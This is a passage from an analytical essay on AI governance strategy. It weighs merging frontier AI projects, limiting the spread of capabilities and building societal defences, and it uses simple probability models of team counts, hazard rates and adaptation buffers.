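A merger would therefore help mainly by ending the rivalry, and this benefit is large in models such as Gan's. The merged project would still have to choose to slow down, and it might not if it saw a foreign programme as its new rival.

A common objection to merging projects is that it creates a single point of failure. Whether one merged project is riskier than five separate ones depends on what has to go wrong. If each of five projects has an independent 10 percent chance that its safety method contains a fatal flaw, and one flaw is enough for a disaster, the total risk is 41 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single project. But if the world needs at least one project to develop a defence, and each has an independent 60 percent chance of doing so, the chance of getting a defence is 99 percent with five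 projects and 60 percent with one.

Merging also concentrates power. Whoever controls the only advanced project could use it against everyone else, with no comparable project to resist them. If merging lowered the yearly risk of an accident from 3 to 1 percent but added a 2 percent yearly risk of such abuse, the total risk would stay about the same. Nobody has good estimates of either risk, and the risk of abuse depends heavily on who would oversee the project.

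### Preparing for a capability to spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues against trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from bad actors. She recommends making better use of "adaptation buffers", the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. She considers this approach more realistic and less authoritarian.

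*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. It recommends that society reduce the harm a given capability causes at a given level of spread.

The choice between the two strategies depends partly on how fast the number of holders grows. If the number grows tenfold a year, a law that halves it delays the spread by less than four months, while a defence that stops nine attacks in ten offsets a full year of growth. A defence that makes successful attacks less harmful keeps its value however many holders there are.

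Defences can use AI too. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues that export controls cannot keep up with technology that is cheap to copy. It recommends training models to recognise normal activity and react to signs of an attack, such as phishing emails or malicious DNA designs. International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* expects this kind of defence to look more like cybersecurity or fraud prevention than nuclear control. In the forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics, experts expected model safeguards and DNA screening to remove most of the added risk, which also gives some support to preparation.

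Keeping the number of holders low is better when a physical bottleneck makes this possible and no adequate defence exists. If a single use could kill millions before a vaccine was ready, a world with five holders would be much safer than one with five thousand, even after good preparation. A defence can also have a flaw that every attacker can exploit, so it may stop nearly all attacks one month and hardly any the next.

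The two strategies also work better together, because limits can give defenders time. For hacking, the best open-weight models were recently about six months behind the frontier. If defenders need a year to prepare for a new capability, they are exposed for the remaining six months. If the chance of a serious attack is 2 percent a month, the risk over that period is 11 percent. Delaying the spread by another three months would reduce it to 6 percent, but only if defenders used the extra time to prepare.

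A delay by the leader alone can shorten the buffer. If the leader demonstrates a capability six weeks later and the open-weight models arrive on schedule, defenders have four and a half months instead of six. They keep the six months only if the followers are delayed by six weeks too. The AI Futures Project expects followers to slow down when they depend on the leader's models.

### What more teams contribute

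The formula for at least one success also applies to good outcomes. More teams make it more likely that somebody finds a vaccine, a software flaw or a better way to control AI. Amodei writes that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. He also describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies adopt one another's published safety methods and copy the practices that attract good staff. Amodei runs one of those companies and so has an interest in the argument, but the benefit is real, and a count of dangerous attempts leaves it out.

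A restriction that stops some teams can also delay this benefit. Suppose each of 100 teams has a hazard rate of 1 percent a year for making the dangerous breakthrough and 2 percent a year for finding a defence that would make it harmless. The chance that the defence comes first is 2/(2 + 1), or 67 percent. Stopping half of the teams delays both events but leaves that chance at 67 percent, because the number of teams cancels out.

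If the teams differ, stopping some of them can change the odds that the defence comes first. Suppose half of the 100 teams are cautious, with a 3 percent hazard of finding the defence and a 0.5 percent hazard of making the breakthrough, while the careless half have hazards of 1 percent and 1.5 percent. The chance that the defence comes first is again 67 percent. It rises to 86 percent if only the careless teams stop, and falls to 40 percent if only the cautious ones do. Voluntary restraint can therefore make the breakthrough more likely to come first if only the most careful developers practise it, unless they use the time to work on defences.

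Having fewer teams can also help if much of the defensive work happens outside those teams. If universities and governments add a combined defensive hazard of 100 percent a year to the field of 100 equal teams, the defence comes first 75 percent of the time. With 50 teams, that rises to 80 percent, because the outside work continues unchanged while the number of dangerous attempts halves.

More teams may also bring more scrutiny, since competitors have a reason to look for one another's mistakes. But independent evaluators can provide scrutiny too, so it doesn't require more developers. Amodei wants the law to require companies to give these evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

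How much restriction is worthwhile also depends on the benefits lost. If each team has a 0.1 percent chance of the breakthrough, halving a field of 100 teams removes about 0.09 percentage points of risk per team stopped. Halving a field of 3,000 removes only about 0.012 points per team, so if every team is equally useful, the same reduction in risk means losing about eight times as much benefit. But if most of the 3,000 teams are duplicating one another's work, stopping half of them would lose far less than half of the benefit.
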